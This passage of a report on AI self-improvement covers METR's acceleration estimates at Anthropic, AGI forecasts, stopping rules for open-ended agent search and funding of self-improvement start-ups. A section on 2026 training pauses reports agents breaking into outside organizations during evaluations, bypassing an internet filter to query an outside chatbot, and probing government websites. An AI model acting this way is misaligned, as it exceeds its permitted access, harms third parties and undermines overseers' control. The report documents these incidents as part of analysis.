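That works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that keep getting cheaper. As Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the past gain in efficiency came from changes that pay off mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which *T* is the computing used for training and *C* is the capability of the resulting model:

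$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further has no effect until the company adds chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the past may be a poor guide. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. If chips had been scarce, researchers might have looked for and found different methods.

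The available data can't settle this. Two of the paper's authors had earlier tried to measure how well research labor can replace experiments, but the results were inconclusive. As a cheap substitute, the paper proposes asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

The months it takes to train a leading model from scratch also limit the speed of progress. A better training method does little for the next round of research until a new model is ready, and the eight-week doubling in the table's top row would leave little time to train one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay along with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, added training time to its own model in August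 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

In another, slower loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. This loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone, but it depends on construction, power supply and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

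### Why the loop might fizzle out

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could accelerate for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that ideas get harder to find and that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. He also points out that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess.

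Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, a fixed difference in points corresponds to fixed odds of winning, so a player who steadily gains 400 points a decade improves their odds against the same opponent tenfold every decade. AI benchmarks have the same problem. The effect on self-improvement depends on how much extra research a one-point gain makes possible, which can't be read from the shape of the curve.

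The argument about the slowest part is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training depends on two processes whose costs add up, so that

$$\frac{1}{A}=\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}$$

If two components cost the same and AI makes one almost free, overall efficiency only doubles, however capable the AI is. Some components also have limited room for improvement. Code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves one component and then stalls until it can improve the next.

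The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that limits on computation would eventually stop any self-improving program from improving further, and that programs with different starting points would converge on similar designs as they approached those limits. He may be right, but a limit far above human ability would have no effect on when AGI arrives. A system could pass human ability while still accelerating and slow down much later.

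Open-ended systems have usually stalled early. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, small programs competed for space in a computer's memory. Parasites evolved, and then hosts that could resist them, but after a while Tierra stopped producing anything fundamentally new. DeepMind's AdA leveled off after about a month. These results are warnings for anyone who, like Clune, hopes to start from something simple. They are weaker evidence about language models, which start with a large part of human knowledge and can work on problems from outside a small simulated world.

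### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. They estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If *a*/*b* is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which is about 15% more research per point.

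The actual return seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and gave engineers no clear benefit at the time. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it.

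Even the 9% is probably too high. It relies on employees' own estimates, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. One influential trial in 2025 found that AI made engineers less productive. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research and criticized its use of a similar staff survey, objecting to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions. It also noted earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers (METR, 2026).

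But the return per point also seems to be rising, which a two-year average doesn't show. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors write that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Better evidence about one company came in September 2026, when Anthropic published an index of how far AI had automated its research. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At that point the company saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

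METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it calls that figure very uncertain too, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

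The central measurement is scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

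Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also agreed with METR that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and that the pace could increase further.

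A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because a good tool can double the speed of research once and then leave it there. For self-sustaining acceleration, each improvement in AI has to add enough research to produce the next one sooner, with no additional people or chips. The evidence on that is thin. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' rule, this doubling would meet the threshold if the newer model scored no more than 4.5 points higher. At twice the historical rate of 15 points a year, models gain that much in about two months, so a doubling that took longer would fall short. METR considers these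 reports very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### Benchmarks and messy work

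Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks that benchmark trends are misleading because they rely on tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looks instead at how AI performs on research inside OpenAI and Google. He uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the time a person would need. On OpenAI's internal work, he finds that the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so his evidence and METR's come mostly from different companies.

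METR's own test of AI models as researchers supports part of his case. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each further 1% improvement would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models the record-holding code from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. The models made only small contributions.

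*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly, but people still have to pick the rest. If each new model reaches a little higher, it brings another quick harvest. Someone who measures progress during that harvest could think it looks like the start of an explosion.

Naam's evidence and METR's may both be sound. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which make AI useful across the economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. AGI could remain a long way off despite this progress, unless the narrow system discovered a method that made AI better at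 everything, such as a way to learn new skills from very few examples.

### The AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project has responded to the METR report with a much earlier forecast. In August 2026 it was mainly forecasting when the "automated coder" would arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its preferred method starts with the current "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals.

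Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed at 20. The excess over one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and leads to the spring of 2028. But Kokotajlo also thought the current uplift could be as low as 1.04. Growing the excess from 0.04 to 19 would take 8.9 doublings, or nearly four years.

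The group also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and got similar dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar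 work will arrive before 2028.

Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of their model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | median February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in research gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | late 2027 |
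| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent than they look, since several use data from Anthropic and the February date depends directly on METR's estimate. METR got an acceleration of 1.4 when it included all developers' models. If that figure is right and AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3. That is at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

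Other readers of the METR report have also shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Why other forecasts are decades later

Most surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Metaculus is a forecasting site where anyone can submit a prediction.

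| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI passes a harder set, including a physical task | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
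| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The wording of the question explains some of the difference. In the AI Impacts survey, the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. This gap suggests that many of the researchers surveyed had no settled view of the timing. The AI Futures milestone is less demanding than either, because it concerns only research at an AI company.

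These forecasts also depend on assumptions. The AI Futures forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is a large assumption when AI executives are calling for one. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century and that people agree it has. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Including the remaining 20% moves the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving to some years after 2050.

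Some of the remaining disagreement comes from when the forecasts were made. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed answered before coding agents came into wide use, and the experts on the 2026 panel answered before METR's staff had entered Anthropic. But forecasters also disagree about how much weight to give to the feedback loop. Those who expect AI research to remain short of chips, data or human judgment will project that past trends slow down, while those who expect the loop to close will project that they speed up. In August 2025, METR asked for the probability that growth in effective computing (computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

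In Jones's model, two forecasters who agree about everything up to the first doubling, but put *a* − *b* at 0.3 and −0.3, would differ by 25 years on the date of the tenth doubling. One year of faster progress at one company is not enough to choose between their forecasts, especially when the estimate of how much faster depends on which models are compared.

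## When should a self-improvement run stop?

The people running a self-improving system have to keep deciding whether to pay for another round. An ordinary engineering project ends when the product meets its specification, but under one formal definition of open-endedness, an open-ended system will always go on to produce something more complex.

### No last record

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, give this definition. They treat an evolving system as a computer program that moves from state to state. Write *S*(*M*<sub>0</sub>, *t*) for the state it reaches at time *t* from the starting state *M*<sub>0</sub>, and *C* for a measure of complexity. The system is open-ended if

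$$\forall t\ \exists t'>t:\quad C(S(M_0,t'))>C(S(M_0,t))$$

Under this definition, however complex the system is at a given time, it will be more complex at some later time. Stopping the process therefore always means giving up a more complex system. Unlike the definition by Hughes and colleagues, this one doesn't require an observer, but it does require a measure of complexity.

A common measure of an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that lists every string of 0s and 1s in order is open-ended by that measure, although it never makes anything interesting. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues exclude such cases in two ways. They use measures that treat random strings as simple, so that only structure counts. They also define "strong" open-endedness, in which complexity may drop now and then, but the drops must grow more slowly than the complexity.

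### What undecidability rules out

The main theorem is about a system in a changing environment. A state of the system is "adapted" if a short program can compute the environment from it. If the adapted states show strong open-endedness, no algorithm can compute the times at which they occur. Any algorithm that tries can get only a finite number of those times right.

The proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, anyone could reconstruct the *i*th adapted state from the algorithm, the system's own rules and the number *i*. The algorithm and the rules supply a fixed amount of structure, and infinitely many values of *i* are random-looking numbers that add almost none. The complexity of the adapted states would therefore keep falling back to nearly the same level, which is impossible under strong open-endedness.

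The source of the difficulty is easier to see in a system that runs another program in the background and becomes adapted when that program halts. Predicting when the system will adapt requires predicting whether the program will halt, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

The theorem has little bearing on a finite run. It assumes infinitely many possible states, but a real computer has limited memory and its owner eventually turns it off. It also concerns an endless list of adapted states, but someone looking for AGI needs to recognize only one. The proof doesn't rule out testing the agents a run has already made. It is also unclear whether any program people could run would be strongly open-ended. The paper's one example, based on a model of evolution by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, would require solving the halting problem.

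The result does rule out a general timetable, meaning a formula that takes the initial system and returns all the rounds at which it will have adapted. A practical stopping rule has to rely on what the run has produced so far.

### Spending a fixed budget

The simplest rule is to set a budget and stop when it runs out. The Darwin Gödel Machine stopped after 80 rounds because its designers had set that limit, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues call it an open question whether a longer run would have kept improving. A budget limits the possible loss, but it ends the run regardless of what the search is finding.

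It can also shape what people conclude from a run. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 math problems, all open in August 2026, from a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. Bloom, a mathematician, picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof, so there is little room to dispute whether it succeeded. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

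A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The test could cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 per solved problem. Across all attempts, Astra reportedly solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. If that total includes the original test, the three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each. The same model therefore solves 3% or 7% of the problems, depending on how much someone is willing to spend.

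Even the higher figure is weak evidence of which problems can currently be solved. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 had been solved by late October 2026, with or without AI. An attempt that ends at $300 shows only that this system didn't solve this problem for that amount. The system may even have found the right idea but failed to write it in Lean, a difficulty that Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* lists among the benchmark's limitations.

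Epoch AI publishes its budget and its failures. By contrast, eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI admitted trying other major problems without success but didn't disclose how many or what the failed attempts cost. Without those numbers, outsiders can't work out how long it is worth trying.

### Reaching a target score

A run can also stop once an agent reaches a chosen score. But a search tests many agents, and one of them may reach the target by luck.

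Suppose a run stops when an agent scores at least 60% on a test of 60 tasks. Suppose 41 agents take the test, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, and each has a true success rate of 50%. Any one agent has about an 8% chance of reaching the target, but the chance that at least one of the 41 reaches it is about 96%. The run would almost certainly appear to succeed, even though the agent that reached the target is no better than the rest.

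In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by ranking agents on a deliberately low estimate of their success rate, one that the true rate exceeds with 95% confidence given the results so far. An agent that has solved 5 out of 5 tasks gets about 61%, while one that has solved 45 out of 50 gets about 80%. They also keep some tasks out of the search and use them only to score the winners. Anyone who stops a run at a target score should also test the winner on separate tasks, because the score that triggered the stop is the one most likely to be inflated.

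### Waiting out a dry spell

Another common rule is to stop after *n* rounds without a new best score. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give it some theoretical support. They model progress as finding ever shorter descriptions of the same data, and calculate how likely another breakthrough is, given how long ago the last one came. Under two of the three assumptions they try about what the data is like, the chance is roughly

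$$P(\text{further progress})\approx 2^{-g}$$

where *g* is the gap since the last breakthrough. Every extra unit of gap halves the chance. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter.

This is a reason to prefer searches that have improved recently, but it doesn't give a value for *n*. The gap is measured in bits of program complexity, and converting bits into running time involves a function that grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also stress that late breakthroughs are rare but possible under these assumptions.

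Setting *n* high enough to avoid stopping too early is expensive. If each round has a 5% chance of an improvement, a run will go 20 rounds without one about 36% of the time. To keep the risk of stopping such a run below 5%, an operator has to wait for 59 rounds without an improvement. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's average of $275 a round, those rounds come to about $16,000, nearly three-quarters of the cost of the original run.

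The rule does more damage when it applies to single branches of a search. The best agent in the SWE-bench run descended from agents created in rounds 4 and 56, each of which scored lower than its parent. Dropping every branch whose score fell would have ended this one in round 4. A budget of 56 rounds would also have missed the best agent, which came later.

The version of the system that always built on the highest-scoring agent ended well below the full version, which suggests that the loss would have been real, although another branch might have produced an equally good agent. Some drops in score are also noise, because the tests are small.

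The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps every branch available for further development. Saving the archive also makes stopping the whole run too early a less serious mistake, because someone can restart it later if the underlying model is still available. Money spent on useless rounds, however, can't be recovered.

Continuing a run sometimes brings no improvement. Iacob and colleagues ran a search with a fixed evaluator on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The search created its best coding agent after 429 million tokens, then used another 2.1 billion without finding a better one.

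A period without progress can also mean that a system has reached its limit while the problem still has room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published when GPT-5 was new, gives an example. GPT-5 solved 46% of an earlier set of problems over 32 runs, but only one of those had not been solved in any other run. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems over 16 runs that no other system had solved. More runs of GPT-5 would probably have been a waste, but it would also have been a mistake to give up on the problems.

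### Weighing the next gain against its cost

None of these rules compares what another round costs with what it might bring. The economist Martin Weitzman did so in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined a row of closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and known odds for the prize inside. The searcher may open as many as they like but keeps only the best prize. Each box has a "reservation value" *z*, defined by

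$$c=E[\max(X-z,\,0)]$$

where *c* is the cost of opening the box and *X* the unknown prize. A searcher who already holds a prize worth *z* gains nothing on average by opening the box. Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to open the box with the highest *z* first, and to stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the *z* of every box still closed.

Suppose project A costs $10,000 and is certain to produce an agent worth $55,000. Project B also costs $10,000, but it has a 20% chance of producing an agent worth $100,000 and otherwise produces nothing. On its own, A makes a profit of $45,000 and B an average of only $10,000. But *z* is $45,000 for A and $50,000 for B, so a searcher following the rule starts with B. If B fails, the searcher can still turn to A. This strategy earns $46,000 on average, $1,000 more than starting with A. The same reasoning supports trying an unpromising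 branch of an agent search, because a failure loses only the money spent on the attempt.

However, Weitzman's searcher knows the odds for each box, and opening one never changes another. In a self-improving system, each new agent can create more agents, so opening one box can add others. An agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley–Gödel Machine gets a better estimate by counting the descendants' results, but it must first spend compute creating and testing them.

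The rule is even less useful when the goal is AGI. If someone values AGI at $10 trillion, a training round that costs $0.7 billion is worth paying for whenever its chance of success exceeds about 1 in 14,000. Nobody can estimate such a small chance precisely enough to know when it has fallen below that level, so someone who values AGI this highly and follows the rule would never stop.

### When the test runs out first

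All these rules depend on a score, which can stop rising while the system could still get better. A search can select a better agent only if that agent scores higher on the test.

In an experiment by Iacob and colleagues, an AI agent wrote scientific papers and a fixed AI reviewer decided which to accept. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to score the writer, although half the papers in the human data were rejections. A better writer could no longer score higher than a worse one, so the search had no basis for choosing between them. An operator waiting for a target score would have declared success, and one waiting for scores to stop improving would have concluded that the writer had reached its limit. But the reviewer agreed with the human decisions only about 78% of the time, so its approval was weak evidence of a paper's quality.

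An operator who suspects that the test has become too easy to show further improvement can retest the saved agents on a harder one. If agents that were tied now get different scores, the system was still improving after the old test stopped showing it. But someone has to supply the harder test, and a long run would repeatedly need new ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, though their own system doesn't do this.

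### Agents and evaluators that evolve together

The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces the test automatically. Its name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do too. Each entry in its archive contains the code for agents that do a task, evaluators that judge the results, and an agent that edits all of this code.

The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator scores every agent, so the scores are comparable. The search also develops alternative evaluators and tests them against an "anchor", a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject a paper. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor score is used for the next one. The program then deletes every score that the old evaluator influenced, because a total that mixed scores from two evaluators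 would be hard to interpret. Each epoch is twice as long as the last, which keeps the amount of re-scoring proportional to the length of the run.

The table compares the results with those of similar searches whose evaluators (or tasks, for the robot) stayed the same.

| Task | Fixed evaluation | Red Queen Gödel Machine | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 75.0% | 82.1% | Tests on 28 unseen tasks |
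| Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% | Tests on 166 unseen tasks |
| Writing papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
| Writing proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three AI graders, 20 problems |
| Designing rewards for a jumping robot | 0.306 meters | 0.365 meters | Simulated jumps |

The coding results are weaker than the percentages suggest. The gap is only two tasks on DeepSWE, 23 solved against 21, and three on Polyglot. It is also doubtful that the evolving code reviewer caused the gain on DeepSWE. The run replaced its reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it created the best coder. Iacob and colleagues report that every reviewer before the last one accepted nearly all the code it reviewed, including code that failed the tests, and so gave the search almost no signal. The gain may have come from luck or from edits to code that the coder and reviewer shared.

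The paper-writing result is much larger. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen Gödel Machine, but the acceptance rates are still about 44% and 26% when that reviewer is excluded. No human expert judged the papers, so this shows that the new writer is better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some it had not trained with. For proofs, excluding the system's own grader lowers its score to 4.03, which is better than the fixed-evaluator search (3.60) but about the same as a hand-designed prover (4.08).

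The full DeepSWE search used 2.9 billion tokens, counting each output token as five because output costs more, which is 14% more than the fixed-evaluator search used. It would cost about $14,000 at GPT-5.5's price of $5 per million input tokens, but the run used GPT-6 Astra, whose price may differ. Testing used nearly all of the tokens, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and writing new versions used only 4%. The best coder appeared after 587 million tokens, a fifth of the total, but nobody could have known then that it would remain the best.

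The case for stopping early is clearer for paper writing. After about 45 million tokens, the search had found a writer with a 38.8% acceptance rate. The best writer of the whole run took 222 million tokens to find and reached 40.5%, but the difference between the two is well within the margin of error.

### Losing the yardstick

Replacing the evaluator solves the problem of a test that no longer works, but it removes the fixed standard that a stopping rule needs. An agent's score can fall under a stricter judge even if its code hasn't changed. A target score set in one epoch means something different in the next, and a period without improvement can't be measured across the change. For the paper writers and provers, which have no anchor, the team could name only the best agent of each epoch. They needed a separate, unchanging panel of judges to compare winners from different epochs.

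The evaluators have an anchor, but it limits how far they can improve. If the system compares them on the full anchor set, each new evaluator must get at least one more case right than the last. A set of 100 equally weighted cases therefore allows at most 100 replacements, after which the evaluator is fixed again. As Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, a good anchor keeps the evaluators accurate but confines them to the judgments it contains.

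One attempt to get past this limit adds a moving target. When a reviewer is replaced, the system collects the AI-written papers that reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. This corrected a bias, since the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones, while the new reviewer accepted both at similar rates. However, the new reviewer's accuracy on the human decisions was 80%, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to the human decisions and how much to the collected AI-written papers.

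Once the target moves, replacements are no longer guaranteed to end across epochs. The operator has to choose between a fixed target, which makes progress measurable but limits it, and a moving target, which removes the limit but leaves no common scale for detecting that progress has stopped.

### The training runs that halted in 2026

AI companies halted large training runs in 2026 for safety reasons, not because a model had reached a goal or stopped improving. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organizations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment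 and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had bypassed an internet filter on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

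The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. A company can meet that condition without knowing how far its models are from AGI. The pauses also didn't stop progress across the industry. In October, METR's staff were still measuring an acceleration at Anthropic.

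## Who would pay for research with no end date?

Private investors and the customers of large AI companies pay for most of the work on self-improving AI, and research grants pay for a little of it. An open-ended project has no completion date, so each of these funders has to decide how long to keep paying without a final result.

### Grants and donations

In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues thank the Vector Institute (an AI research center in Toronto), the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Futures, Canada's science funding council NSERC, and a private donor, Rafael Cosman. The governments of Ontario and Canada and the Vector Institute's corporate sponsors also provided resources. The acknowledgments give no amounts. Zhang and colleagues state that sponsors and employers did not influence the experiments or the decision to publish.

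An NSERC Discovery Grant suits open-ended research because it supports a researcher's general line of work, usually for five years, and doesn't require a product at the end. But these grants are typically worth tens of thousands of dollars a year. That is enough for a run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which cost $22,000, though it is nowhere near enough to train a leading model. Clune and four of his co-authors on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper now work at a company with far more money.

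### Start-ups built on self-improvement

That company, Recursive Superintelligence, announced $650 million of funding in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, GV (formerly Google Ventures) and Greycroft led the round, and AMD's venture arm and Nvidia joined it. GV argues in *Recursive Superintelligence* that AI should be able to improve itself because it consists of code and can now write code. This argument leaves out the expensive part, which is finding out whether the new code is better.

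Several other companies raised large sums for related work.

| Company | Funding round | Valuation | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricursive Intelligence | $35 million, December 2025 | $750 million | AI that designs the chips that train better AI |
| Ricursive Intelligence | $300 million, January 2026 | $4 billion | The same |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | $5.1 billion | AI that learns from its own experience, without human data |
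| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million, May 2026 | $4.65 billion | AI that improves itself through open-ended search |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Not disclosed | AI that runs experiments, starting with AI research |

Ineffable is the closest to Clune's idea of starting from something simple. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, he describes a system that "can just learn and learn and learn forever". Ricursive, a different company from Recursive, has a narrower aim and a clearer market. It launched with plans to offer its chip-design platform to other companies (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025).

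Former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean co-founded Discovery Loop, which has 43 people and claims to have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. The company plans to be its own first customer. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that Dean announced no product or launch date.

The 2026 funding rounds in the table total $3.25 billion, less than the cost of five of the large training runs discussed earlier. In October, a Chinese trade article, 虎嗅网's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), counted more than $5 billion raised by all such start-ups since the start of the year, though its count was incomplete. It also found that no company had closed the self-improvement loop.

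Much of this money goes straight to cloud companies. Recursive, which has about 25 employees, committed about $410 million to a single contract with Amazon Web Services, according to *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026). At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent enough H100 time for about 60% of one large training run. Recursive expects later contracts to be bigger.

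Some investors also supply the start-ups they fund. Google and Nvidia both invested in Ineffable. Two months later, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's chips, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Part of their investment can therefore return to them as sales, even if the research fails.

Other investors can profit without waiting for AGI if they can sell their shares to someone more optimistic about reaching it. Ricursive's valuation rose more than fivefold in less than two months.

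### The large laboratories

The largest AI companies spend far more. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the year before, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their planned spending. Most of this money pays for data centers that also serve ordinary customers, so only part of it goes to AI research.

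OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from such companies. The table gives recent figures for both. "Cash burn" is the cash a company spends minus the cash it takes in.

| Company | Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Cash burn, 2027 | $40 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Revenue, 2027 | $105 billion | Unnamed sources |
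| OpenAI | Revenue, 2026 | about $35 billion | Press report of a company forecast |
| OpenAI | Cash burn, 2026 to 2030 | $278 billion | Press report of a company forecast |
| Anthropic | Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Public filing |
| Anthropic | Computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Public filing |

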